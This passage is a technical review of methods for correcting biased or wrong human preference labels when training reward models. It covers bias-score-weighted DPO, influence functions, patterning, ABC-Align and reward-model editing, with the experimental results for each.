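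| 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.646 and 0.354 | 1.8 | −1.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.000 and 0.998 | 1.0 | −1.10 |

With a constant β of 1, the lead would be −1.10, so the scores in the third row barely change the error. Two scores equally far above and below the threshold must differ by more than 0.073 to overturn a three-to-one majority, and by more than 0.107 to overturn a five-to-one majority.

The weights depend on where the scores fall relative to the threshold, as well as on the difference between them. In the last row, the judge rates the biased answer as twice as likely to reflect a bias, but both scores are so far below the threshold that both labels keep their full weight. Scores of 0.60 and 0.70 give weights of 0.0025 and 0.0001. The ratio is again 20, but both weights are so small that the question has almost no influence on training.

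Horter and colleagues chose k and θ by trying combinations on validation questions with known ground-truth answers. On BRU, the smaller dataset, they set k to 100 and θ to the median of the bias scores. These settings make the weights nearly all-or-nothing, because a score 0.05 below the median gives a weight of 0.993 and a score 0.05 above it gives 0.007. The median suits BRU because every question contributes one ground-truth answer and one biased answer. On ordinary preference data, where many answers may involve no bias, a median threshold would still down-weight the higher-scoring half.

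### Raters who resist the bias

On a question that misleads most people, the few correct labels are the most valuable. Horter and colleagues give the example of someone with statistical training who reads the description of Linda and still chooses "bank teller". That answer gets a low bias score, so the label keeps nearly its full weight even if most other labels on the question lose theirs.

The effect is large enough to reverse the majority in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, where about 85 in 100 students chose the wrong statement. If the judge gave the right statement a score of 0.30 and the wrong one 0.50, the 15 correct labels would have a total weight of 14.3 and the 85 wrong ones 4.0.

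A question can also look harmless when its answer looks biased. In the asthma example from Horter and colleagues, nothing about a patient with chest pain suggests a bias, but an answer that mentions only the asthma on the chart should get a high bias score.

The score reflects the chosen answer, not the rater's reasoning. If one rater chooses an answer in haste and another chooses it after careful thought, both labels get the same weight. In the experiments, each question therefore has only two weights, one for each answer.

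### Why a low β is not just a smaller loss weight

Developers could also leave β at 1 and multiply each label's loss by its weight. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *SP^2DPO* that no fixed set of loss weights produces the same training steps as setting β for each pair, unless β is the same for every pair, because the effect of β depends on the current gap between the rewards.

In the first row of the table, the ground-truth answer leads by 2.57 when 0.953 and 0.047 are used as β values. At that lead, a biased label with a β of 0.047 pushes against the ground-truth answer with a strength of 0.025, compared with 0.044 if 0.047 were its loss weight. Using both numbers as loss weights would give a lead of 1.90. Both versions rank the ground-truth answer first because they have the same break-even condition.

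### Questions that provoke a bias

Testing the method requires questions with a known correct answer and a known biased answer. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BRU, a dataset of 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, with 15 to 40 questions on each. An experienced psychologist developed the questions with advice from a medical data expert.

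Many of the questions have a clear answer. One is whether eight-letter words with "e" as the sixth letter are more common than eight-letter words ending in "-ness". Every eight-letter word ending in "-ness" has "e" as its sixth letter, so the question has the same logic as the Linda problem. In another, a player has drawn 99 times without success in a game where each draw has a 1% chance of producing a rare card. The chance on the next draw is still 1%.

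Other questions are less clear. In one, 35% of a technology company's employees are engineers and 65% are salespeople, and an employee has won the company's technology innovation competition. According to BRU, the winner more likely works in sales. That is correct only if an engineer is less than 1.86 times as likely to win as a salesperson, and a rater could reasonably expect a larger advantage. A rater who chooses engineering may be reasoning soundly rather than neglecting the proportions. Questions on the base rate fallacy, like this one, are the most common type in BRU, making up 40 of the 205.

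Most of the 20 anchoring questions also differ from a normal preference comparison. One describes how people shop and asks which psychological effect explains their behavior, with anchoring among the four options. It tests whether someone can recognize the bias rather than whether they would fall for it.

CogBias, from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), is much larger, with 30,000 tests of whether language models share 30 biases. The researchers wrote a template for each bias, and GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 management scenarios. They checked 300 tests by hand and found that three had flaws that could affect the logic.

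Each test has two versions of a decision, usually one with and one without the element that causes the bias. In an anchoring test, a marketing manager decides how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. The second version starts with a question about whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. A shift in the answer toward 87% counts as anchoring.

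Bias scores in CogBias usually depend on the relative difference between the two answers:

bias = ±(first answer − second answer) / larger of the two answers.

The sign is set for each test so that a positive value indicates the expected bias. In the halo effect, a good impression of one quality raises the rating of an unrelated one. For example, if someone rates an asset 4 out of 7 without favorable information about an unrelated quality and 6 with it, the bias is (6 − 4) / 6 = 0.33.

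Many CogBias tests therefore have no correct answer. A test can show whether the mention of 87% changed the manager's decision, but not what share of the budget the manager should spend. In these cases, "ground truth" means the option that shows the least bias.

A more serious problem is that the test for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, can mark the better choice as biased. The test offers a choice between a sure gain of *a* and a gamble with equal chances of winning λ·a or losing *a*, where λ is greater than 2. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as more profitable on average and count a consistent preference for the sure gain as loss aversion. But the gamble's average payoff is (λ − 1)·a / 2, which exceeds *a* only if λ is greater than 3. If λ is between 2 and 3, the sure gain is better on average as well as safer. With λ = 2.5, for example, the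 gamble's average payoff is 0.75·a.

Malberg and colleagues asked others to use their dataset only for evaluation, so Horter and colleagues obtained permission to train on it. They left out stereotyping, which they consider a social bias, and kept 29,000 cases on 29 biases.

They reduced each case to two options to make a preference pair. On BRU, they kept the correct option and had a language model select the option that best matched the bias in question. On CogBias, they used the bias measure to select the least and most biased options. They then created four labels for each question, three for the biased answer and one for the ground-truth answer.

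### The judge and the training

The method assumes that a language model can recognize a biased answer even if it would have given that answer itself. Zhong and colleagues provide some support for this. GPT-4 answered 33.2% of the BRU questions correctly without help, 68.3% when the prompt asked it to define cognitive bias and look for examples in the decision, and 79.0% when the prompt named the specific bias. The models they tested are now old, but the size of the improvement suggests that GPT-4 had knowledge about biases that it did not use by default.

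ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking was the judge for BRU. For CogBias, Horter and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023 that they could run themselves. They showed it both answers, asked which was more biased, and then asked again with their order reversed. After a light correction using 20 labeled examples per bias, the probabilities it assigned to the two options became the bias scores.

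Because the judge divides its probability between two options, the two scores for a CogBias question should add up to 1. If one answer scores 0.30, the other scores 0.70, and their weights are 0.953 and 0.0001 respectively. If the judge splits its probability evenly, both answers score 0.50 and both labels get a weight of 0.047. A threshold of 0.40 therefore nearly removes these evenly split questions, which would otherwise teach the reward model the majority's choice.

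Horter and colleagues trained the reward model from Mistral-7B on the weighted pairs, for three rounds on CogBias and four on BRU. The comparison models differed only in β, which was set to 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or chosen at random for each question.

They then used GRPO to train a policy with each reward model. Every prompt ended with an instruction to choose A or B, and the policy could write up to 15 tokens. It generated four answers for each CogBias prompt. An answer with a recognizable letter earned the reward model's score minus the average reward-model score, plus a bonus of 2. An answer without one earned −2. Subtracting the average prevented a reward model's generally high or low scores from changing how strongly the policy learned the format.

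Finally, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 2,900 CogBias test prompts and 50 answers to each of 21 BRU test prompts. Their main measure was how often the policy chose the ground-truth answer. This measure does not depend on any reward model, but the policies only had to choose between two letters, not write a full answer.

### Results with a biased majority

| Training | Ground-truth answers on CogBias | Ground-truth answers on BRU |
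|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Constant or random β | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| β from the bias score | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The policies trained with a constant or random β almost always chose the biased answer, as the algebra for constant weights predicts. Weights based on the bias score prevented this on both datasets, and the differences from all the constant and random versions were statistically significant.

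On CogBias, the policy also did 25.2 percentage points better than Mistral-7B had done before training (95% confidence interval 23.3 to 26.9). The interval reflects the variation between test prompts, so it does not show how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training.

The 8.3-point improvement over the untrained model on BRU was not statistically significant. The test had 21 questions, so each was worth 4.8 points and the improvement amounts to fewer than two questions. The experiment supports the claim that the weights protect a policy from biased labels, but it does not show that the policy became less biased than the untrained model.

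The untrained model is also an imperfect baseline. Mistral-7B-v0.1 was not trained to follow instructions, and it scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of its errors may have come from the format or from a tendency to choose one letter, and any training on these questions might correct such errors.

### Results at other label ratios

Horter and colleagues repeated the CogBias experiment with different numbers of biased labels.

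| Truthful labels : biased labels | Constant β = 1 | β from the bias score | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 34.8 |
| 1 : 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% | 65.8 |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% | 51.7 |
| Random number of biased labels | 49.3% | 83.7% | 34.4 |

The results for constant β closely match the algebra. At 1:1, the labels on each question cancel out, so the best-fitting lead is zero and the policy performs about as well as a coin flip. At 1:3, the biased answer has the higher reward and the policy nearly always chooses it. Adding more biased labels widens the reward gap, but the ranking is already wrong, so the score stays at 1.8%.

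The policy with a constant β at 1:1 is a better reference than the untrained model because it learned the format from labels that favored neither answer. Its score of 47.9% suggests that learning the format accounts for only about 5 of the 25 points gained at 1:3. At 1:5, the policy with bias-score weights scores only 5.6 points above this reference.

The 1:1 result also shows that the improvement comes from the judge's scores. The raters' labels cancel out at that ratio, so only the scores can break the tie, and the policy should be right about as often as the judge. The judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs, and the policy chose the ground-truth answer 82.7% of the time. A slight advantage in weight is enough for the truthful labels at 1:1, but at 1:3 and 1:5 they need more than three and five times the weight of the biased ones. The policy's score falls at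 those ratios because the judge's scores do not provide that advantage for every kind of question.

Horter and colleagues also report that the policy with bias-score weights beat the policy with constant β in direct comparisons, with win rates ranging from 61.9% at 1:5 to 90.1% at 1:1. These figures are weaker evidence because the reward model that judged each contest had also trained one of the two policies.

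### Scoring the question as well as the choice

An earlier version of the method had a second score, D_s, for how likely the question was to provoke a bias:

β = σ(k · D_s · (θ − D_f)).

If D_s is close to 0, β is close to one half whatever the rater chose. If D_s is 1, the formula is the same as the final one. Horter and colleagues compared three versions on BRU.

| Information used to set β | Ground-truth answers | Biased answers |
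|---|---|---|
| Question and chosen answer | 50.2% | 47.1% |
| Chosen answer only | 54.6% | 43.4% |
| Question only | 9.4% | 89.4% |
| None (β = 1) | 9.9% | not reported |

The version that used only the question replaced the two answers' scores with their average, so both labels on a question had the same weight. The policy did no better than with a constant β. This is the clearest experimental evidence that the weight has to depend on which answer was chosen.

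The comparison between the first two versions is much less certain. Horter and colleagues conclude that the question score made the results worse, and suggest that it added nothing because the judge is already given the question when it scores the answer. But the version that used only the chosen answer scored 54.6% in the ablation and 49.2% in the main BRU experiment, which used the same formula. That 5.4-point difference is larger than the 4.4-point difference between the two versions. With 21 test questions, the ablation cannot show whether the question score does any harm.

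### A second model and new questions

Horter and colleagues repeated the CogBias experiment with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Its share of ground-truth answers rose from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after, a gain of 14.2 points, compared with 25.2 for Mistral-7B. They also stored the Qwen policy's weights at lower precision to save memory and sampled eight answers per prompt instead of four, so the smaller gain may not be due to the model itself. They report no Qwen policy trained with a constant β, although the algebra gives no reason to expect a better result from one.

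The Mistral policy trained on BRU was tested on 100 anchoring prompts from CogBias to see whether it had learned something general. It chose the ground-truth answer 44.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model (p = 0.001).

The evidence is weak for their claim that this is a transfer of knowledge about anchoring. BRU has only 20 anchoring questions, about 16 of which would have been in the training set, and most of those ask for an analysis of someone else's behavior. The correct letter was A in half of the test prompts and B in the other half, so guessing would have scored 50%, and the trained policy still scored below that. Practice in choosing a letter could also explain part of the gain. The researchers could have measured how much by testing a BRU policy trained with a constant β, but they did not include one.

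They also checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. The policy trained on CogBias scored 0.5 points lower than the untrained model, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 0.0, so any loss on this test was small. Horter and colleagues take the result as evidence that general performance did not suffer, but TruthfulQA doesn't measure other abilities, such as writing or mathematics.

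### Simpler uses of the same judge

The constant values of β in the experiment applied to every label. The experiment did not compare against a constant weight on flagged labels only, such as 0.05 for every choice with a bias score above the threshold, or against discarding or reversing those labels. All of these methods use the same judge, and a constant weight on flagged labels can satisfy the break-even condition. The experiment therefore shows that information about the chosen answer helps, but not that a smooth formula works better than a simple cutoff.

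On BRU, the difference is probably small. With k = 100, the formula gives most labels a weight close to 0 or 1, which is almost the same as discarding the flagged ones. The judge was also very accurate on this dataset. Biased labels outnumber truthful ones three to one before filtering, but if a filter kept 98% of the truthful labels and 2% of the biased ones, truthful labels would outnumber biased ones by about 16 to 1.

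Training a reward model on the judge's choices alone would have been another useful baseline. On CogBias, such a model might come close to the judge's 82% accuracy, well above the 67.6% that the weighted labels achieved at 1:3. The simulated raters favored the biased answer on every question, so their labels could only pull the reward model away from the judge's correct verdicts. The main reason to keep real raters' labels is that raters often know things a judge does not, but the simulated raters in this experiment had no such knowledge to contribute.

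*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared removing suspect pairs with reversing their labels on four ordinary preference datasets. One method flagged a pair if GPT-4o scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. Another flagged a pair if most of six public reward models preferred the rejected answer. Yeh and Li trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on each version of the data and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

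| Treatment of the data | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs flagged by GPT-4o | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse pairs flagged by GPT-4o | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Remove pairs flagged by most reward models | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse pairs flagged by most reward models | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

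Removing suspect pairs gave better results than reversing their labels in all eight comparisons. When a detector wrongly flags a correct label, removal only loses that label, while reversal replaces it with a wrong one. This favors the approach of Horter and colleagues, since a β near zero has almost the same effect as removal. The quality of the detector also made a large difference. Removing the pairs that GPT-4o flagged improved the score on three datasets but lowered it on HelpSteer2, while removing those flagged by a majority vote of reward models improved it on all four.

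Yeh and Li looked for labels that were wrong for any reason, and they did not add a biased majority to the data. So their results cannot show how removal would compare with reversal on CogBias, where reversal could correct many wrong labels.

### Weights for single comparisons on ordinary data

The closest relative of the bias-score method is the one that He and colleagues propose for DPO. Language models look at each preference pair and estimate two numbers between 0 and 1: how large the difference between the answers is, and how confident they are that the recorded choice is objectively justified. The product of these numbers sets β:

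β = 0.03 + 0.27 × (size of difference × confidence).

If the difference is 0.5 and the confidence is 0.8, β is 0.138. If the confidence is 0, β is 0.03. Like the bias score, this weight depends on which answer the rater chose. It could in principle overturn a three-to-one majority, but never one of more than ten to one, because the highest possible β is ten times the lowest.

He and colleagues give a low β to a correct label on a minor difference, such as style, because the choice matters little. Horter and colleagues would give the same label nearly full weight as long as the choice did not look biased.

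He and colleagues calculated weights for 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback, using three language models and three versions of the instructions to reduce the influence of any single judge. They trained four models with these weights and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests. After a correction for answer length, the weights gave a higher win rate than a carefully tuned constant β on two of the four models. The main practical benefit of the weights was that developers no longer had to search for the best constant for each model.

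That is much smaller than the 66-point effect on CogBias. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, and the majority label is probably wrong on few questions, so adaptive weights have much less to correct.

A learned model can replace the judge. Xu and colleagues assume that the rater first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that distraction or deliberate tampering may then reverse the recorded choice. A neural network uses the prompt and the two answers to estimate the chance of a reversal. This avoids the judge's cost and biases, but the network has to learn to recognize wrong labels from the same labels it is supposed to correct.

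Other signals of reliability have helped little, if at all. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* reports tests of more than ten such signals on six preference datasets, including the rater's English proficiency, signs of fatigue and the number of reviews an answer had received. On four of the datasets, weighting comparisons by the best signal changed the prediction error by no more than 0.0002, which is practically zero. On the other two, it made predictions worse.

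These results are compatible with the ones on CogBias. A rater's English proficiency is the same whichever answer they choose, so a weight based on it cannot directly favor the truthful labels on a question. The tests also measured how well a model predicted the recorded choices. If most raters share a bias, a reward model that corrects for it will predict their choices less accurately and so score worse on these tests.

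## Corrections anchored in trusted data

A judge that scores every label has to recognize a bias each time it appears. Developers can avoid this if they have a small set of comparisons whose labels they trust. They train a reward model in the ordinary way, then trace its errors on the trusted set back to the training labels that caused them.

Even randomly scattered errors are hard to find without trusted labels. Luo and colleagues show that their method, which uses no trusted labels, recovers reversed labels only when the gap between the two answers exceeds a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With one label per comparison, this limits what any method can recover.

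### Tracing errors back to labels

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find biased labels. For each training label, the method estimates how extra weight would change the reward model's loss on a trusted validation set. A positive influence means the label raises this loss.

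For a single question, the formula is short:

influence = −(slope of the trusted loss × slope of the label's loss) / curvature of the training loss.

Suppose biased labels outnumber truthful ones three to one. The fitted model then gives the ground-truth answer a lead of −1.10, or a 25% chance of winning. If the trusted set includes this comparison with the correct label, the slope of the trusted loss is −0.75. A truthful training label has the same slope, and a biased one has a slope of 0.25. The curvature is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, so each biased label has an influence of +1 and each truthful label −3. These signs are correct even though most of the labels are biased, because the trusted label determines them.

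Each preference pair's gradient has 42 million numbers, so Min and colleagues compressed it to about 65,000 and approximated the curvature of the loss. For 100,000 pairs, compressing the gradients took 11 hours and computing the influences took another 92 seconds.

Tests of the method used 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. One version had 6.6% of its labels reversed to favor longer answers, and another had 4.2% reversed to favor sycophantic ones. The validation sets contained comparisons in which the chosen answer was helpful and either concise or free of flattery. A reversed label had a higher influence than an unreversed one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% by chance.

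At the same false-alarm rate, Min and colleagues' influence functions caught more reversed labels than GPT-4o did, by about 5 percentage points for length and 15 for sycophancy. However, Min and colleagues asked GPT-4o which answer was more helpful, while Horter and colleagues asked their judge which was more biased, so the result does not show that influence functions would beat a bias score.

The method also found errors in the original data. People who checked the 100 labels with the most harmful influence on the concise set judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. But they judged 38 of the flagged labels correct and 15 pairs tied, so reversing every flagged label would have introduced almost as many errors as it removed. Min and colleagues report that reversing a small number of harmful labels in the simulated data improved accuracy, but they measured this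 on the same validation sets they had used to select the labels.

About 50 trusted comparisons were enough to detect the simulated biases, as long as the comparisons resembled the training data. When they came from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the 80% figure fell to 62%.

Influence can also guide raters. In a simulation, an expert and a non-expert weighted qualities such as correctness and brevity differently. The expert labeled 432 pairs and the non-expert 8,218. Adjusting the non-expert's priorities to fit the labels that helped on the expert's pairs raised agreement between the two by 15.8%. The simulated non-expert was a formula, and real raters may find such advice harder to follow.

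### Patterning: solving for the weights

Influence functions score labels one at a time, whereas patterning, the method Wang and colleagues tested, calculates a weight for every pair so that the weights together produce a chosen change in the model.

The desired change comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Every answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairs of correct and incorrect answers have three levels of difficulty, depending on their styles. The correct answer is more elaborate in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in Hard pairs. A reward model that relies on style does well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

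Wang and colleagues first trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork collection. It ranked 87.6% of Easy pairs correctly but only 42.4% of Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing.

They then sampled many slightly altered versions of this model that still fit the training data well. For each version, they measured the loss on the training pairs and on each level of RM-Bench. These measurements give the susceptibility of a benchmark level to a training pair:

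susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the level, loss on the pair − average training loss).

If versions that fit a pair unusually well also do well on Hard pairs, the susceptibility is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

Next they set a target for the three losses. Their main target was (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower one on Normal and Hard pairs. It makes sense to ask for worse results on Easy pairs because the model owed part of its success there to style. The weight of each pair is

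weight = 1 + α × s,

where the values of s are the smallest set of changes predicted to move the losses in the target's proportions, and α = 250 sets the strength. Finally, they trained a new reward model with these weights.

When a weight came out negative, as it did for 5.3% of pairs, Wang and colleagues reversed the label and used the weight's absolute value. This only roughly matches the effect of the negative weight. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the reversed label produces a gradient 7.4 times as large as the negative weight would.

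The table gives the accuracy of the original and retrained models, averaged over five training runs. The second target has separate goals for five kinds of prompt, which makes fifteen losses in total.

| Test | Original | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: style favors the correct answer | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal: same style | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard: style favors the incorrect answer | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
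| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the three-loss target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard pairs, fell by 14.0 on Easy pairs, and barely changed overall. The new model relied less on style but was no better at identifying the correct answer when the styles matched. Some bias remained, since its accuracy still differed across the three levels, and a model unaffected by style would score about the same on all of them. On Hard pairs, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% for chat prompts but stayed at about 29% for coding prompts.

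The weights tended to be lower when the chosen answer was longer, but length alone did not explain them. When Wang and colleagues calculated weights from length alone, the model overcorrected and ranked 72% of Hard pairs correctly but only 46% of Easy ones. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. They did not tune the strength of this simpler correction, so a milder one might have worked better.

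### A side effect on safety

The largest side effect appeared on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. In these pairs, the correct answer helps the user and the incorrect one refuses. Accuracy on the Easy version fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Because each weight belongs to a specific pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the pairs that caused the loss of accuracy. They found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and patterning had reversed 27% of their labels because it wrongly treated a good reason to prefer the longer answer as a length bias. Resetting the weights of these pairs to 1 reduced the loss from 44.1 points to 13.3 without lowering accuracy on Hard pairs overall.

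The fifteen-loss target limited the same drop to 1.7 points without a manual repair. But it reversed 18% of all labels and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for the simpler target.

### Reusing the weights

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs. Developers may need to do this only once, because the weights also worked for related models. With the weights from the 9B model and the three-loss target, accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B. It rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

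RM-Bench was both the target and the main test, so the gains on it may overstate how much patterning reduced the bias. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing their targets. They also list a reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 26 million curated pairs, that ranked 86.5% of Hard pairs correctly. Better data can therefore improve accuracy much more than reweighting, but it costs more to collect. Developers could also combine the two.

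### A few human labels and many machine labels

Patterning takes its trusted answers from a benchmark, where unit tests and known solutions determine the correct answers to coding and mathematics questions. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on a small set of human labels. It assumes that a teacher, either a language model or an existing reward model, labels a much larger set and may be biased.

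At each training step, the method calculates three updates to the reward model and mixes them:

update = a × (human labels, small set) + b × (teacher's labels, large set) + (1 − a − b) × (teacher's labels, small set).

The two updates computed from the teacher's labels are equal on average, so the expected combined update is a times the human-label update plus (1 − a) times the teacher-label update. If B is the average difference between the teacher-label update and the human-label update, the combined update has a bias of (1 − a)·B.

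Setting a to 1 removes the bias, as an earlier method called PP-SSL does. However, the update then depends heavily on a few human labels and remains noisy however many labels the teacher adds. ABC-Align accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. With a very large teacher-labeled set, the best value is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where n is the number of human labels and S measures the part of their noise that the teacher's labels cannot predict. If B is zero, a is 0 and training follows the teacher. If B² equals S/n, a is 0.5, and if it is nine times as large, a is 0.9. The exact values of B and S are unknown, so the method adjusts a and b during training.

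Frankel and colleagues tested this on reward models with Skywork data, treating the recorded labels as human. When 1% of the pairs kept their human labels and a random 20% of the teacher's labels were wrong, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for the human labels alone. They then raised the share of human labels to 5% and used teachers whose errors were concentrated on features such as length and formatting.

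| Teacher's agreement with the human labels | Human labels only | Simple pooling | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (untrained) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every teacher, but the best teacher agreed with the human labels more often than any model trained with its help, so using that teacher directly would have worked better. Even with an untrained teacher, whose labels carried no information about preferences, ABC-Align gained 5 points over the human labels alone, so that gain must have come from something else.

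### When the trusted labels share the bias

ABC-Align treats the human labels as the truth, so B measures only how far the teacher departs from them. If most people share a bias that the teacher lacks, the correction would move training toward the bias. Suppose that 85% of the human labels on the Linda problem choose the wrong statement, and that the teacher always chooses the right one. If a reward model learns only this comparison from 50 human labels, B² is 0.72 and S/n is about 0.003. The formula then sets a above 0.99, and the reward model learns the human mistake. If the teacher makes the same mistake equally often, B is zero and the method doesn't detect the mistake.

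Labels described as human also don't always come from people. In the version of the Skywork data that Wang and colleagues used, about 30% of the pairs came from a collection in which an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen answers and a base model wrote the rejected ones. The experiments therefore test how well ABC-Align recovers a reference set of labels, whatever their source.

Developers can spend more on each label when the trusted set is small. For example, they could pay raters for correct answers and let them discuss the questions, which greatly reduced errors on the Linda problem in the study by Charness and colleagues. This would be expensive for 70,000 comparisons but feasible for a few hundred.

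### Editing a trained reward model

Some corrections change the finished reward model instead of the training labels. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the last layer, which multiplies the model's internal representation of an answer, h, by a list of weights, w, to produce a score.

Their method starts with seven named features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. A small network learns to detect each one from measurements of the text and, for most features, from rewritten answers that have more or less of it. The researchers then find the direction C in which h tends to move with the feature and change the weights to

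w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C.

If λ is 1, the score no longer responds to movement in that direction. For each feature, the method uses the λ that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it selects the features that affect the scores most, without needing preference labels.

The table shows average accuracy for five reward models. RRM is an existing method that continues training on additional preference pairs.

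| Benchmark | Original | RRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 real comparisons in which people chose the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. Style always favors the wrong answer on this benchmark and on Hard pairs, so a model could improve on both by penalizing length. The scores would not measure any loss on pairs where the longer answer is better. Patterning had such a loss on Easy pairs.

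The researchers also trained policies with GRPO. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. A separate language model rated answer quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited one. For a second policy, the edit made answers shorter and less sycophantic but left quality unchanged. These results are useful because most tests of reward models don't measure the effect on what policies write.

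BiasReducer can correct only the features on its list. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose the features. This explainer reads two answers and describes a feature that may explain why one scored higher. Another model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Training makes the explainer more likely to produce explanations that pass. For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

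In 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious features, including padding, polished language, repetition of the user's details, and precise statements of uncertainty. For example, adding a confidence level of 80–90% to an estimate can make an answer appear more credible, even when nothing supports that number.

They then added these features to rejected answers and continued training the reward model, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with their counterexamples. As a control, they trained another copy on the same number of ordinary pairs.

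| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original / ordinary pairs / altered pairs | JudgeBiasBench: original / ordinary pairs / altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% / 74.8% / 77.8% | 62.6% / 65.1% / 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% / 76.2% / 78.7% | 69.0% / 70.1% / 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | 76.9% / 77.6% / 78.0% | 75.8% / 76.4% / 76.6% |

Ordinary extra training accounts for more than half of the gain on RewardHackBench. The altered pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench for the first two models but almost no difference for the third. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, changed by less than 2 points in each case.

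### What each method needs

None of these methods removes the need for judgment about what counts as a bias. They differ in where developers have to supply it.

| Method | What developers must trust | Does someone name the bias first? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | About 50 or more labels on similar data | Yes, through the choice of trusted comparisons | Labels that people review or reverse |
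| Patterning | A benchmark with correct answers | The benchmark must vary the biased feature | The weight of every pair |
| ABC-Align | A small set of human labels | No | The mix of human and machine labels |
| BiasReducer | Ordinary preference pairs | Yes, from a list of seven features | The last layer of the reward model |
| RewardExplainer | Ordinary preference pairs and a judgment about which features are irrelevant | No | Additional training pairs |

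RewardExplainer used GPT-5.5 to help decide which features were irrelevant to quality. Developers therefore still rely on a language model's judgments about bias, but they can check six feature descriptions more easily than thousands of bias scores.

Influence functions are the easiest method to start with when developers already suspect a particular bias, because they need few trusted labels and produce a list that people can inspect. Patterning is more useful when a benchmark can measure the fault but the labels causing it are unknown. ABC-Align suits projects whose main problem is a biased teacher, since it relies on sound human labels.

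### Style biases and errors of reasoning

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on length, formatting, tone and sycophancy. Horter and colleagues simulated a majority of raters who make the same reasoning error, but none of these experiments did.

The mathematics results show why success with style may not carry over. With the three-loss target, patterning raised accuracy on Hard mathematics pairs from 21.4% to 35.2%, but when the two answers had the same style, accuracy fell slightly, from 60.6% to 58.4%. Patterning made the reward model less reliant on misleading style but no better at recognizing correct mathematics.

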